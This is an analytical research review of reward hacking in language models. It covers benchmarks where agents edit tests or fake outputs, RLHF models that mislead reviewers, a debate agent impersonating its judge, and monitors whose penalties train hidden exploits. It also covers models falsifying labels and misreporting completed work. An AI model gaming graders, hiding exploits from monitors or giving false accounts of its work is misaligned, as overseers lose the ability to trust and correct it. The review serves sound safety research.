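### Tests that contradict the task

On ordinary tasks, researchers have to decide whether a passing solution is an exploit. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided most of this difficulty by making the tests contradict the task. They took coding tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and either changed one expected answer to a wrong one or added a second check that contradicted the first, so an agent that followed the written specification had to fail the tests. They instructed the agent to put the specification first,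 leave the tests alone, and stop if it found a flawed test.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests included one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong answer. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. For example, GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any text, so that two incompatible tests both passed.

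The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. With the same change, o3's rate fell from above 85% to 33%. Some of the exploitation under loose instructions may be a reasonable guess about what the user wants, especially since the loosest version told the agent to pass all the tests. That explanation is less plausible for the 76% rate, which came under strict instructions.

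Models also exploited graders less when they had an acceptable alternative. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for a human, GPT-5's exploitation rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let models skip impossible items in the data entry task, exploitation fell below 3% for every model except Grok, which fell to 7%. Permission to skip worked less well on their coding tasks. In the same study, forbidding the specific exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but also had less effect on coding. Such instructions would probably do less in practice, because developers can only forbid exploits that someone has already thought of.

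Repairing the grader can also reduce exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compared its normal setup with one that moved the grader out of the agent's reach, removed stray files that contained answers, randomised intermediate results and checked each step. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to about 0.8%. The share of tasks that models completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Since the models were the same in both conditions, most of these exploits depended on weaknesses that better engineering could remove.

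Some benchmarks are harder to repair. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) used one agent to attack benchmarks and another to patch them. The success rate of known attacks fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench.

### Habit or plan

The gridworld results and the calculation above show that selection alone is enough to produce exploitation, as Hubinger's critic argued. They don't show that frontier models exploit graders without planning, and other evidence suggests that they often plan. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale. In one case, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

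Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how long models reason to try to tell whether exploits are impulsive or deliberate. More reasoning should reduce impulsive exploits if the reasoning is sound, but it could increase deliberate ones. All six models exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model exploited less with more effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models also exploited as much or more with no reasoning. These results weakly support deliberation and suggest that some exploits need no written reasoning.

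*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* provides evidence that a model's ability to predict the grader matters. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to also show, when asked directly, that they knew what the evaluator would accept and how to exploit it. This is consistent with hacking depending on such knowledge, although larger models might acquire both abilities for some other reason.

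Training can also make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) measured this dependence in two models before and after training that rewarded hacking. It increased in both, and by much more in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had reported that the trained gpt-oss-120b also reasoned more explicitly about reward.

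The two accounts from 2019 are less opposed than they appeared. Training can reinforce a particular trick, but it can also reinforce the habit of working out what the grader will accept. An agent with that habit plans its next exploit, though it can acquire the habit without anyone, including the agent, intending it. Much of the danger lies in the model's reasoning, as Hubinger argued, but his critic was right that training can produce that reasoning without any forethought.

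A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a flawed grader and the other with a sound one, and then give both an unfamiliar grader. If only the copy trained with the flawed grader exploited the new one, the cause would be that its training had rewarded exploits. If both copies did, the cause would more likely be the style of reasoning that RL encourages.

### What else a model learns from hacking

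In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to exploit graders changes in other ways. They first gave a model knowledge of reward hacks, either through its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because the hacks worked there.

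The model learned to hack, as expected, but it also misbehaved in ways the training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage code while working as a coding agent. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

Three measures worked: preventing the hacking itself, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. With this prompt, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The rewarded actions were similar with and without the prompt, so the effect of the reward must have depended on how the model interpreted its actions. A calculation like the one above, which tracks only the frequency and score of each method,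 leaves this out.

Because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks, the study provides little evidence about how often a model would discover them unaided. In the example above, this would be like starting with the shortcut already appearing in far more than 1% of attempts. The documents may also have affected what the model learned from hacking. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to hack through RL and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. The two experiments probably differ in several other ways, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's result, but it does mean that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour without reliably doing so.

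The idea that hacking spreads is older than either study. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models in simple environments that the models could game, and some of them then altered their own reward function in a harder environment.

### How exploitation changes with ability

Exploitation doesn't require much ability. The smallest model in Çağatan and Zhao's study had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and it still learned the loop in Boat Race. Above that level, the studies have conflicting results on whether more capable models exploit graders more or less.

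Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *SpecBench* (2026) found, by contrast, that stronger coding agents had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though the gap was never zero. This gap partly reflects skill, since a weak programmer who tries honestly will also pass the visible tests more easily than the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks.

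*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives some support to that suspicion. When its tasks became harder while the available exploits stayed the same, all 13 models exploited more. Claude Opus 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.2%, and o3's rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The pattern across models is significant, though the rise for Opus is too small to be significant by itself.

In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on tasks derived from easier originals, which seems to contradict this. But none of its tasks has an honest way to pass, so an easier original only makes the code easier to understand, which makes cheating easier. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied the difficulty of the exploit directly by changing how well it hid a file containing the solution to a word game. Models hacked less as the file became harder to find, and two of the five hacked every time it was in plain view and never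 when it was hidden at all. All three results fit the view that exploitation depends on how hard the exploit is compared with honest work.

On that view, greater ability can raise or lower the rate. In the earlier example, suppose a better model tries the shortcut in 10% of attempts instead of 1%, because it notices more openings. If its honest work still succeeds 20% of the time on a task, the shortcut reaches half of all attempts after about 27 updates instead of 57. If its honest work now succeeds 90% of the time, that takes about 220 updates. The better model would look safer on a benchmark of fixed difficulty, but could look worse on one that gets harder as models improve.

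The training method can also reverse the trend. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of different sizes with three RL algorithms. With DAPO, hacking fell sharply between 2 and 8 billion parameters, though its rate at 8 billion, the lowest of the three algorithms, was still 45.5%. Models trained with RLOO remained vulnerable at every size. Finished models from different companies differ in training method as well as ability, which may be why AISI found no clear trend among the five models it tested.

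## Gaps in the overseer's knowledge versus flaws in the grader

An agent that rewrites a test to match its wrong answer gets full marks from a script that doesn't check how the agent passed. Whether this is an example of the informed oversight problem depends on who counts as the overseer. If it is, the early theory already covered most of the failures of 2025 and 2026. If it isn't, those failures are examples of a more ordinary problem, and most failures of the kind Christiano described may be still to come.

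### A strict and a broad reading

On a strict reading, the problem concerns facts that a capable and careful overseer cannot recover. The original wording on Arbital supports this reading, because it describes the overseer as "a strong agent B with a utility function U", and a ten-line script is not strong and has no utility function. The strict reading excludes most of the exploits that METR and others found, because a competent person who reads the transcript can see what the agent did. In those cases, nobody read the transcript before the agent got its score, or developers chose a cheap grader.

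On a broad reading, the overseer is whatever computes the reward. Most graders base the reward for an output y on only part of what the agent did, which we can call s(y). If a good output y₁ and a bad output y₂ have s(y₁) = s(y₂), they get the same reward. In the invoice example, s is the number of passing tests, which is twelve whether the agent repairs the function or edits the test. The overseer of the cat pictures faced the same kind of tie. On this reading, practitioners dropped the assumption of a smart overseer from the start. The overseer of the CoastRunners boat, which dates from the same year as Christiano's problem statement, was a points counter.

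On both readings the scores are tied, but the readings differ on how much effort it takes to break the tie. A few lines of code that compare the test file before and after would distinguish the honest repair from the edit. Nothing in the encrypted picture distinguishes it from a clean one, so the overseer would need access to the agent's own computation. The library example falls in between. An overseer could find the copied book by reading for 1,100 years, so "cannot recover" has to mean "cannot recover with any effort someone would be willing to make". The difference between a grader flaw and a knowledge gap is therefore one of degree, although the time needed ranges from a second to more than a thousand years.

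The broad reading makes the theory too easy to confirm. Every grading script leaves something unchecked, so every exploited script would count as an informed oversight problem, and the theory's remedies are far more than is needed when locking a test file would fix the flaw. The strict reading assumes an attentive overseer, which few training runs have. It still seems better for judging a forecast, provided that each case includes an estimate of how much effort it would have taken to find the missing fact.

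### An edited test, a faulty program and a copied text

The edited test file is a grader flaw on the strict reading, because the list of changes exposes it in seconds. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a harder variant, in which a model gives a user a desirable answer and alters a file, unobserved, so that the answer appears to be true. RL reinforces this because it earns a high reward. If the evaluator can consult a record of file changes, the case is no harder than the invoice edit. If no such record exists and the model leaves no other trace, even a careful evaluator may be unable to detect the change afterwards. Whether such a case is a knowledge gap or a grader flaw can therefore depend on what the developer chose to log.

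A subtly wrong program that passes review is harder to classify. The reviewer has the whole program and can run it, so nothing is hidden, and the reviewer misses the fault through lack of effort or understanding. The strict reading of the informed oversight problem also requires the agent to use a fact that the overseer lacks. If the agent made a mistake and the reviewer overlooked it, neither knows about the fault. The case comes closer to the informed oversight problem if training has shaped the code around what reviewers tend to check, even if the agent could not describe that pattern.

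The plagiarised text fits the strict reading best, because the fault lies in where the text came from, and a reviewer could study the essay for a week without finding it. But how hard plagiarism is to detect depends on how many sources there are to check. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, copied official fixes from version histories, a very small set of sources, so anyone who compared its answers with those histories could catch it. A model that rewords a passage it memorised in training leaves no such record. On the broad reading, both cases are knowledge gaps, because a test script passes a copied fix and an original one alike.

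### Reviewers with three or ten minutes

The case of the faulty program most needs evidence, because how we classify it depends on what real reviewers can do in the time they have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with about 150 hours of human work in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the agent usually learns from a reward model's scores.

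One task was to answer a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program for an algorithmic problem. Thirty-five evaluators hired online had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write tests and run it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RL without knowing which were which. For the question task, Wen and colleagues tried a reward model built for that task and a general one trained on ratings from a public chatbot site.

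| Setup | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RL | All judgements that were wrong, before and after RL | Change in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

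The outputs barely became more correct, if at all. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The rates in the first column cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The reviewers put no less effort into the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

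The programming experiment shows how a weak grading script can lead human reviewers to misjudge programs. Reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the reviewer's first test. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, even though RL had never used those tests. In one pair of examples, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but was caught at once, while the program from after training passed only 26.8% of them but passed every test the reviewer tried. Programs written after training were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers depended more on their tests.

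People without a time limit had written an average of 34 tests per problem for the dataset, so a careful overseer could have found these faults. On the strict reading, the failure started with a flaw in the grader, but that flaw produced an agent whose mistakes competent people missed. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

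### A dispute over what the reward model should have seen

The experiment has drawn serious criticism from Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the reward model in the question task scored a question, two answers and an argument without ever receiving the passage, so it could reward arguments for sounding plausible but could not check them. The code also cut the passages given to the agent to a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that language models process). GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the remaining text.

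Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer agent and giving both models the full passage. The agent's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward hacking disappeared. They then removed the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation, although the post says it is. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the task-specific version.

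In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's group replied that they had withheld the passage to simulate people who have no time to check a long article. This reply has some merit, because a passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the evaluators had three. But the original paper does not mention the restriction, and it presents the training as standard practice.

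The dispute is partly about whether the missing passage was a flaw in the grader or a realistic model of an overseer with too little time. The shortened passages matter more for the informed oversight problem. Because of them, the agent could not have known the right answer in most training examples, so the overseer had no such knowledge to miss. At most, the agent "knew" that it had invented the quotations in its argument. The question results are therefore a poor example of an informed agent, whichever side is right about the reward model.

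The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. With only ten reviewers and a p-value of 0.049, the result is still only suggestive.

### When the judge knows less than the agent

A judge can have less information than an agent, or less ability. Several debate experiments create an information gap by giving the debaters a text that the judge cannot read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) survey this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and note that debate can then beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from debaters quoting evidence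 the judge lacked. This resembles the library problem, except that an opponent can tell the judge which book is relevant.

Elasky and colleagues tested gaps in ability, using judges that could read the whole task and the proposed answer but were weaker than the models that wrote the answers. On one set of logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. A second copy of the stronger model acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. The critic improved judgement over consultancy in three of five model pairings. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges approved was 7.3 to 10 percentage points lower. Approving wrong answers is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards bad work, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

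The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less on its own once a critic was present. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the result shows how a judge can have access to the relevant fact and still fail to use it.

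No agent was being trained against any of these judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one against a judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF replaces human feedback with a model's. The agent was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model trained on competition mathematics, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The agent started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

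Without a critic, the agent's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its outputs contained it. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The experiment was designed to study an overseer that can't follow the agent's mathematics, yet the agent relied heavily on a trick that needs no mathematics and that a person would spot immediately. A weak judge has both gaps in its knowledge and cruder flaws as a grader, and the agent seems to have learned to exploit the cruder flaws easily.

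Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to be a critic too, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked answers against a key. Removing the judge's chain of thought and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words made it easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate made up for much of the loss.

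The critic exploited the judge too. In early experiments with no word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also cut short some explanations that might have helped. Against the weakened judge, the critic bluffed and made up quotations. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Even an honest critic may therefore struggle to close a gap in the judge's understanding.

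People may respond to debate differently from weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known science and technology. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Even after reading a debate, people chose the wrong one of two statements 42% of the time, so an agent trained on their verdicts would often earn reward for false claims.

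Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead gives the stronger player about 91% of the points. They also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated success rates of 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% in a game about hiding backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fall further for stronger systems. Because the gap was the same in all four games, the differences in success rate must come from the tasks. How easily the weaker side can check a claim probably explains much of the variation.

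These experiments put a weaker judge over a stronger agent, the situation addressed in the 2018 papers on debate and amplification. They don't test the 2016 claim that a *smarter* overseer can fail. A direct test would give a weak agent a source that a stronger judge can't see, train the agent on the judge's scores, and measure how often it learns to copy the source.

### Why weak graders persist

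RL needs a score for every attempt, so a training run with 1,000 updates and 1,000 attempts per update needs a million scores. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct judgement of an answer and $1.50 for each wrong one, so a million judgements would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. At three minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A million ten-minute code reviews would take 83 years, whereas a script can run two unit tests for each attempt in a fraction of a second.

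These prices are for hurried judgements, which the trained models learned to get past. Wen and colleagues say that establishing true correctness, which usually takes several experts with no time limit, is too expensive for large-scale training. Elasky and colleagues point out that developers usually collect human ratings in advance, so the ratings cover outputs from an earlier version of the agent and may not reflect its newest tricks. Model judges are faster, but they also have to be cheap. Kenton and colleagues asked theirs for eight verdicts on every attempt, which would be eight million verdicts in a run of this size.

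Christiano had considered this problem. He expected good reward functions to take far more computation than the agent's own actions, and hoped for learning methods that need those rewards only occasionally. An overseer that used ten times as much computation as the agent would then be feasible if it scored fewer than one action in ten. In practice, developers often rely on an easily computed proxy throughout training.

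Cost is a better explanation for why developers didn't read transcripts carefully than for why they left test files unlocked. Reading transcripts costs money for every attempt, while protecting a script once covers every later run. But checking many graders is still expensive. If a company trains on 10,000 different tasks, each with its own grader, spending an hour inspecting each one would take five years of full-time work and would not catch every flaw.

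Random audits offer a cheaper compromise, using the principle that Saunders took from Bentham. Suppose a script scores a million attempts and a person reviews one in every thousand. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 167 hours. If an exploit gains the agent 1 point, a penalty of more than 1,000 points makes it unprofitable on average. And if 5% of attempts use the exploit, reviewers will see about 50 examples, so even an agent that learns by trial and error will feel the penalty. (Such large, rare penalties would make training unstable unless developers smoothed them somehow.)

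Auditing would work for the edited test file, because a reviewer who looks will recognise it. It would do little about plagiarism from an obscure source, because the reviewer could read the copied text and still approve it. Audits reduce the attention that oversight requires but don't supply the missing fact, so they are a fairly good practical test of whether a failure came from saving effort on review or from a gap in the reviewer's knowledge.

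### What better graders leave behind

The repairs in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* showed that better graders remove some of the problem. But the models compared had already finished training, so they had no chance to learn subtler exploits under the repaired grader. The result is therefore little evidence of what models would find during a long training run.

Training favours the highest-scoring behaviour that the agent can reach. Suppose that editing the tests scores 1, writing a program tailored to the tests scores 0.9, and honest work averages 0.6. Locking the test file removes the first option, so the tailored program then scores highest. If honest work averaged 0.95 instead, the same repair would make honest work score highest. So whether the agent switches to a subtler exploit depends on how well it can do the real task and how often it happens to try that exploit.

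The experiments show both gaps in the overseer's knowledge and flaws in the grader. Wen and colleagues' models competed more honestly when the full set of tests replaced the two easiest. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, adding a critic stopped the impersonation, but the agent still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Where a complete test suite or an answer key exists, a better grader can remove most of the incentive to cheat. Without either, developers must rely on a judge, and the judge's knowledge limits how well the grading can work.

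Removing crude exploits will also increase the share that come from knowledge gaps, even if their number stays the same. If 90 of every 100 exploits come from grader flaws and 10 from knowledge gaps, eliminating 80 of the 90 raises the share due to gaps from 10% to 50%. Exploits of knowledge gaps will also be harder to count, because the people counting them have the same gaps.

Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. Overseers may keep up if criticism improves faster than answers become harder to criticise. Oversight will be hardest for work with no answer key. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents meant to automate alignment research must learn to perform "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" reliably. For such tasks, a developer can lock every file and still not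 know whether the research is right.

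## When models hide what they have done

A complete and true account from a model of its own work could fill some of the gaps in an overseer's knowledge. The retrospective claim gives some reason for hope, because if models conceal reward hacking only under specific training pressure, a developer who avoids that pressure can expect them to hack openly. The evidence depends on which output is examined, since a model can be candid in its chain of thought and misleading in its final report.

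### Hacking in plain view

The best support for the claim comes from 2025, when METR found that o3 and similar agents accurately described their exploits in both their output and their chains of thought, and that the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. METR thought this was good because it made the problem easy to spot. When METR later asked o3 about one such plan, o3 answered that the plan went against the user's intention.

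METR's sample of chains of thought probably makes o3 look more open about its hacking than it was. The sample consisted mainly of the 15 cases that a classifier had rated most suspicious, and a classifier that reads reasoning will tend to rate hacks as more suspicious when the model discusses them. Any hacks that o3 didn't mention were therefore less likely to be among the 15.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* instead detected exploits from logs of what the agents did. It found that 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, even though the models had not been trained to expect this particular monitor and the instructions did not mention oversight. But the models often presented an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero described submitting its empty model file as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". A monitor looking for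 an admission of cheating could miss that, although the model stated what it was doing.

Some of the newest models still reason openly about breaking rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from AISI's tests of the model, released that September, on simulated cybersecurity tasks. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to lead Astra out of bounds, its chain of thought always included reasoning about the task's scope, but Astra still often attacked targets outside it. The tasks were long and difficult, so Astra may have needed to write out its reasoning to make progress.

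### A penalty for being noticed

An obvious way to stop reward hacking is to have a monitor look for it during training and penalize the model when it finds any. METR warned that this would discourage hacking somewhat, but would also encourage hacks that the monitor can't detect. It cited the best-known evidence for this, a March 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. Under strong pressure from a monitor, their model learned to evade it instead of reliably giving up the hacks. METR called the evidence limited and wanted more experiments.

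In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI draws the same lesson from its earlier work. Rewarding a model for a chain of thought (CoT) that looks well behaved may teach it to leave out incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI says it has shown that this can happen, so it has a policy against grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models.

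The penalty has this effect because it applies to being noticed and not to the act. Suppose an exploit earns the agent g, a monitor notices the exploit with probability q, and the agent loses c each time it does. The exploit's expected reward is then

g − qc.

The agent can avoid the penalty by doing honest work, but it can also keep the exploit and lower q. If c is zero, q makes no difference, so training creates no incentive to hide the exploit.

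Suppose an agent exploits its grader openly in 79% of attempts, exploits it without leaving a trace in the chain of thought in 1%, and works honestly in 20%. Exploits earn 1 point and honest work averages 0.2. The developer adds a monitor that detects 90% of open exploits and 10% of hidden ones, and subtracts a point for each exploit detected. Open exploits now average 0.1 points and hidden ones 0.9. With the update rule and step size from the earlier shortcut example, training proceeds as follows.

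| Updates | Honest work | Open exploits | Hidden exploits | Attempts the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 71% |
| 20 | 22.5% | 72.9% | 4.6% | 66% |
| 40 | 22.4% | 59.2% | 18.4% | 55% |
| 60 | 15.4% | 33.3% | 51.3% | 35% |
| 80 | 6.1% | 10.9% | 83.0% | 18% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 95.7% | 12% |

Hacking has risen from 80% of attempts to 98%, but a developer relying on the monitor would think it had fallen by more than four-fifths. This can happen even if the agent has no information about the monitor, because training reinforces the attempts that the monitor happens to miss.

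The penalty would work with other numbers. If the agent never hides an exploit, training has nothing hidden to reinforce, and honest work slowly replaces the open exploits because it earns 0.2 and they earn 0.1. If honest work averages 0.95, it earns more than the hidden exploits too. So a monitor's penalty is most dangerous when the agent is bad at the task and sometimes manages to hide its exploits.

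METR suggested that it is safer to use the monitor to find exploits and then repair the scoring function. A repair removes g from the formula, so the exploit earns nothing whether or not anyone notices it, and hiding it has no value. This takes more work than subtracting a point, and it requires a scoring function that someone can repair.

RL still puts some pressure on the chain of thought when graders can't see it, because it adjusts the probability of everything the model wrote during an attempt, including the reasoning before the action. If a model reasons that a script checks only a file's format, fakes the file and loses reward, training makes both the fake and the reasoning less likely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an indirect pressure of this kind, in which models reach high-reward answers more easily if they avoid lines of reasoning that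 can end in low-reward ones. Limits on length also give models an incentive to write less reasoning.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points to some evidence that RL on outputs alone has changed what models write in their chains of thought, an effect known as spillover. The same weights produce the answers and the reasoning, so a model that learns not to mention something in its answers may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too. Redwood's reviewer thought it very plausible that spillover matters more than the accidental grading of chains of thought, which he had been asked to assess.

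### Reports and answers to questions

Most users read only a model's final report, which training usually scores. A rater who can't check the work will probably prefer "the function now works" to "I could not fix the function", and so will reward some false reports of success. For a similar reason, the reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved more wrong programs after the model's training. A model that admits a failure loses reward, even though nobody intends to train it to avoid detection.

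OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for false reports in two ways. In the first test, it chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and counted misleading claims in the final message, such as claims to have verified something or completed an action. In a simpler test, it gave the model a task that needed a search tool, made the tool unavailable, and checked whether the model disclosed this in its final message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported about four times as often as Astra in the coding tasks and failed to mention the broken tool about ten times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions its products normally include to discourage deception, so the results don't show how often either model misreports in ordinary use.

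The improvement did not carry over to the next model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, in Digital Trends, reports that it was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. A stronger tendency to finish tasks may have made false reports more likely, but OpenAI had not identified the cause. The press reports give no rates, so the size of the change is unknown.

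Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and use RL to reward the correct behaviour. Whether this produces honesty depends on how well the graders can tell true reports from false ones. If they catch only clumsy falsehoods, the example above applies to reports as well as to hacks.

There is less evidence of outright denial. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra answered some follow-up questions by repeating false claims to a human or leaving an earlier falsification uncorrected. Seventeen falsified runs are too few to give a good estimate of how often Astra sticks to a false account.

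When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the original rate. So the behaviour depended on what Astra believed was at stake, though Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. In its chain of thought, Astra expressed awareness that it was being evaluated in about 41% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

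Models can also be more candid in their reasoning than in their answers. In its 2025 study, OpenAI asked o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while they could still see their earlier reasoning. The questions helped a monitor detect misbehaviour, but less so when the monitor saw only the model's answer and not the new chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that the models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user". This fits the training-pressure account fairly well, because training usually scores the answer but not the reasoning.

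OpenAI compared this method to another it was working on, training models to confess. A confession is a separate report, written after a task, in which the model describes its own conduct. Rewarding confessions raises the same problem as rewarding the informative reports that Christiano considered in 2016, because the agent may keep silent, or misbehave to have something to confess.

Suppose the developer avoids both by giving 0.5 points for any accurate confession and never letting it affect the score for the task. An agent that works honestly and accurately reports having nothing to confess averages 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. One that exploits the grader scores 1 if it denies doing so and 1.5 if it admits it. The agent scores higher by confessing, but it also still scores higher by exploiting the grader. Such training would reveal hacking without reducing it, and the developer would have to use the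 confessions to repair graders. Someone would also have to judge whether each confession is accurate, which is hard wherever the judge lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Influences missing from the chain of thought

The claim that models conceal things only under specific pressure is weakest for the chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often reasoning models mention what influenced their answers. In experiments of this kind, researchers put a hint in the prompt and, if it changes the model's answer, check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. They don't have to rely on the model's account of what influenced it, because they planted the hint themselves.

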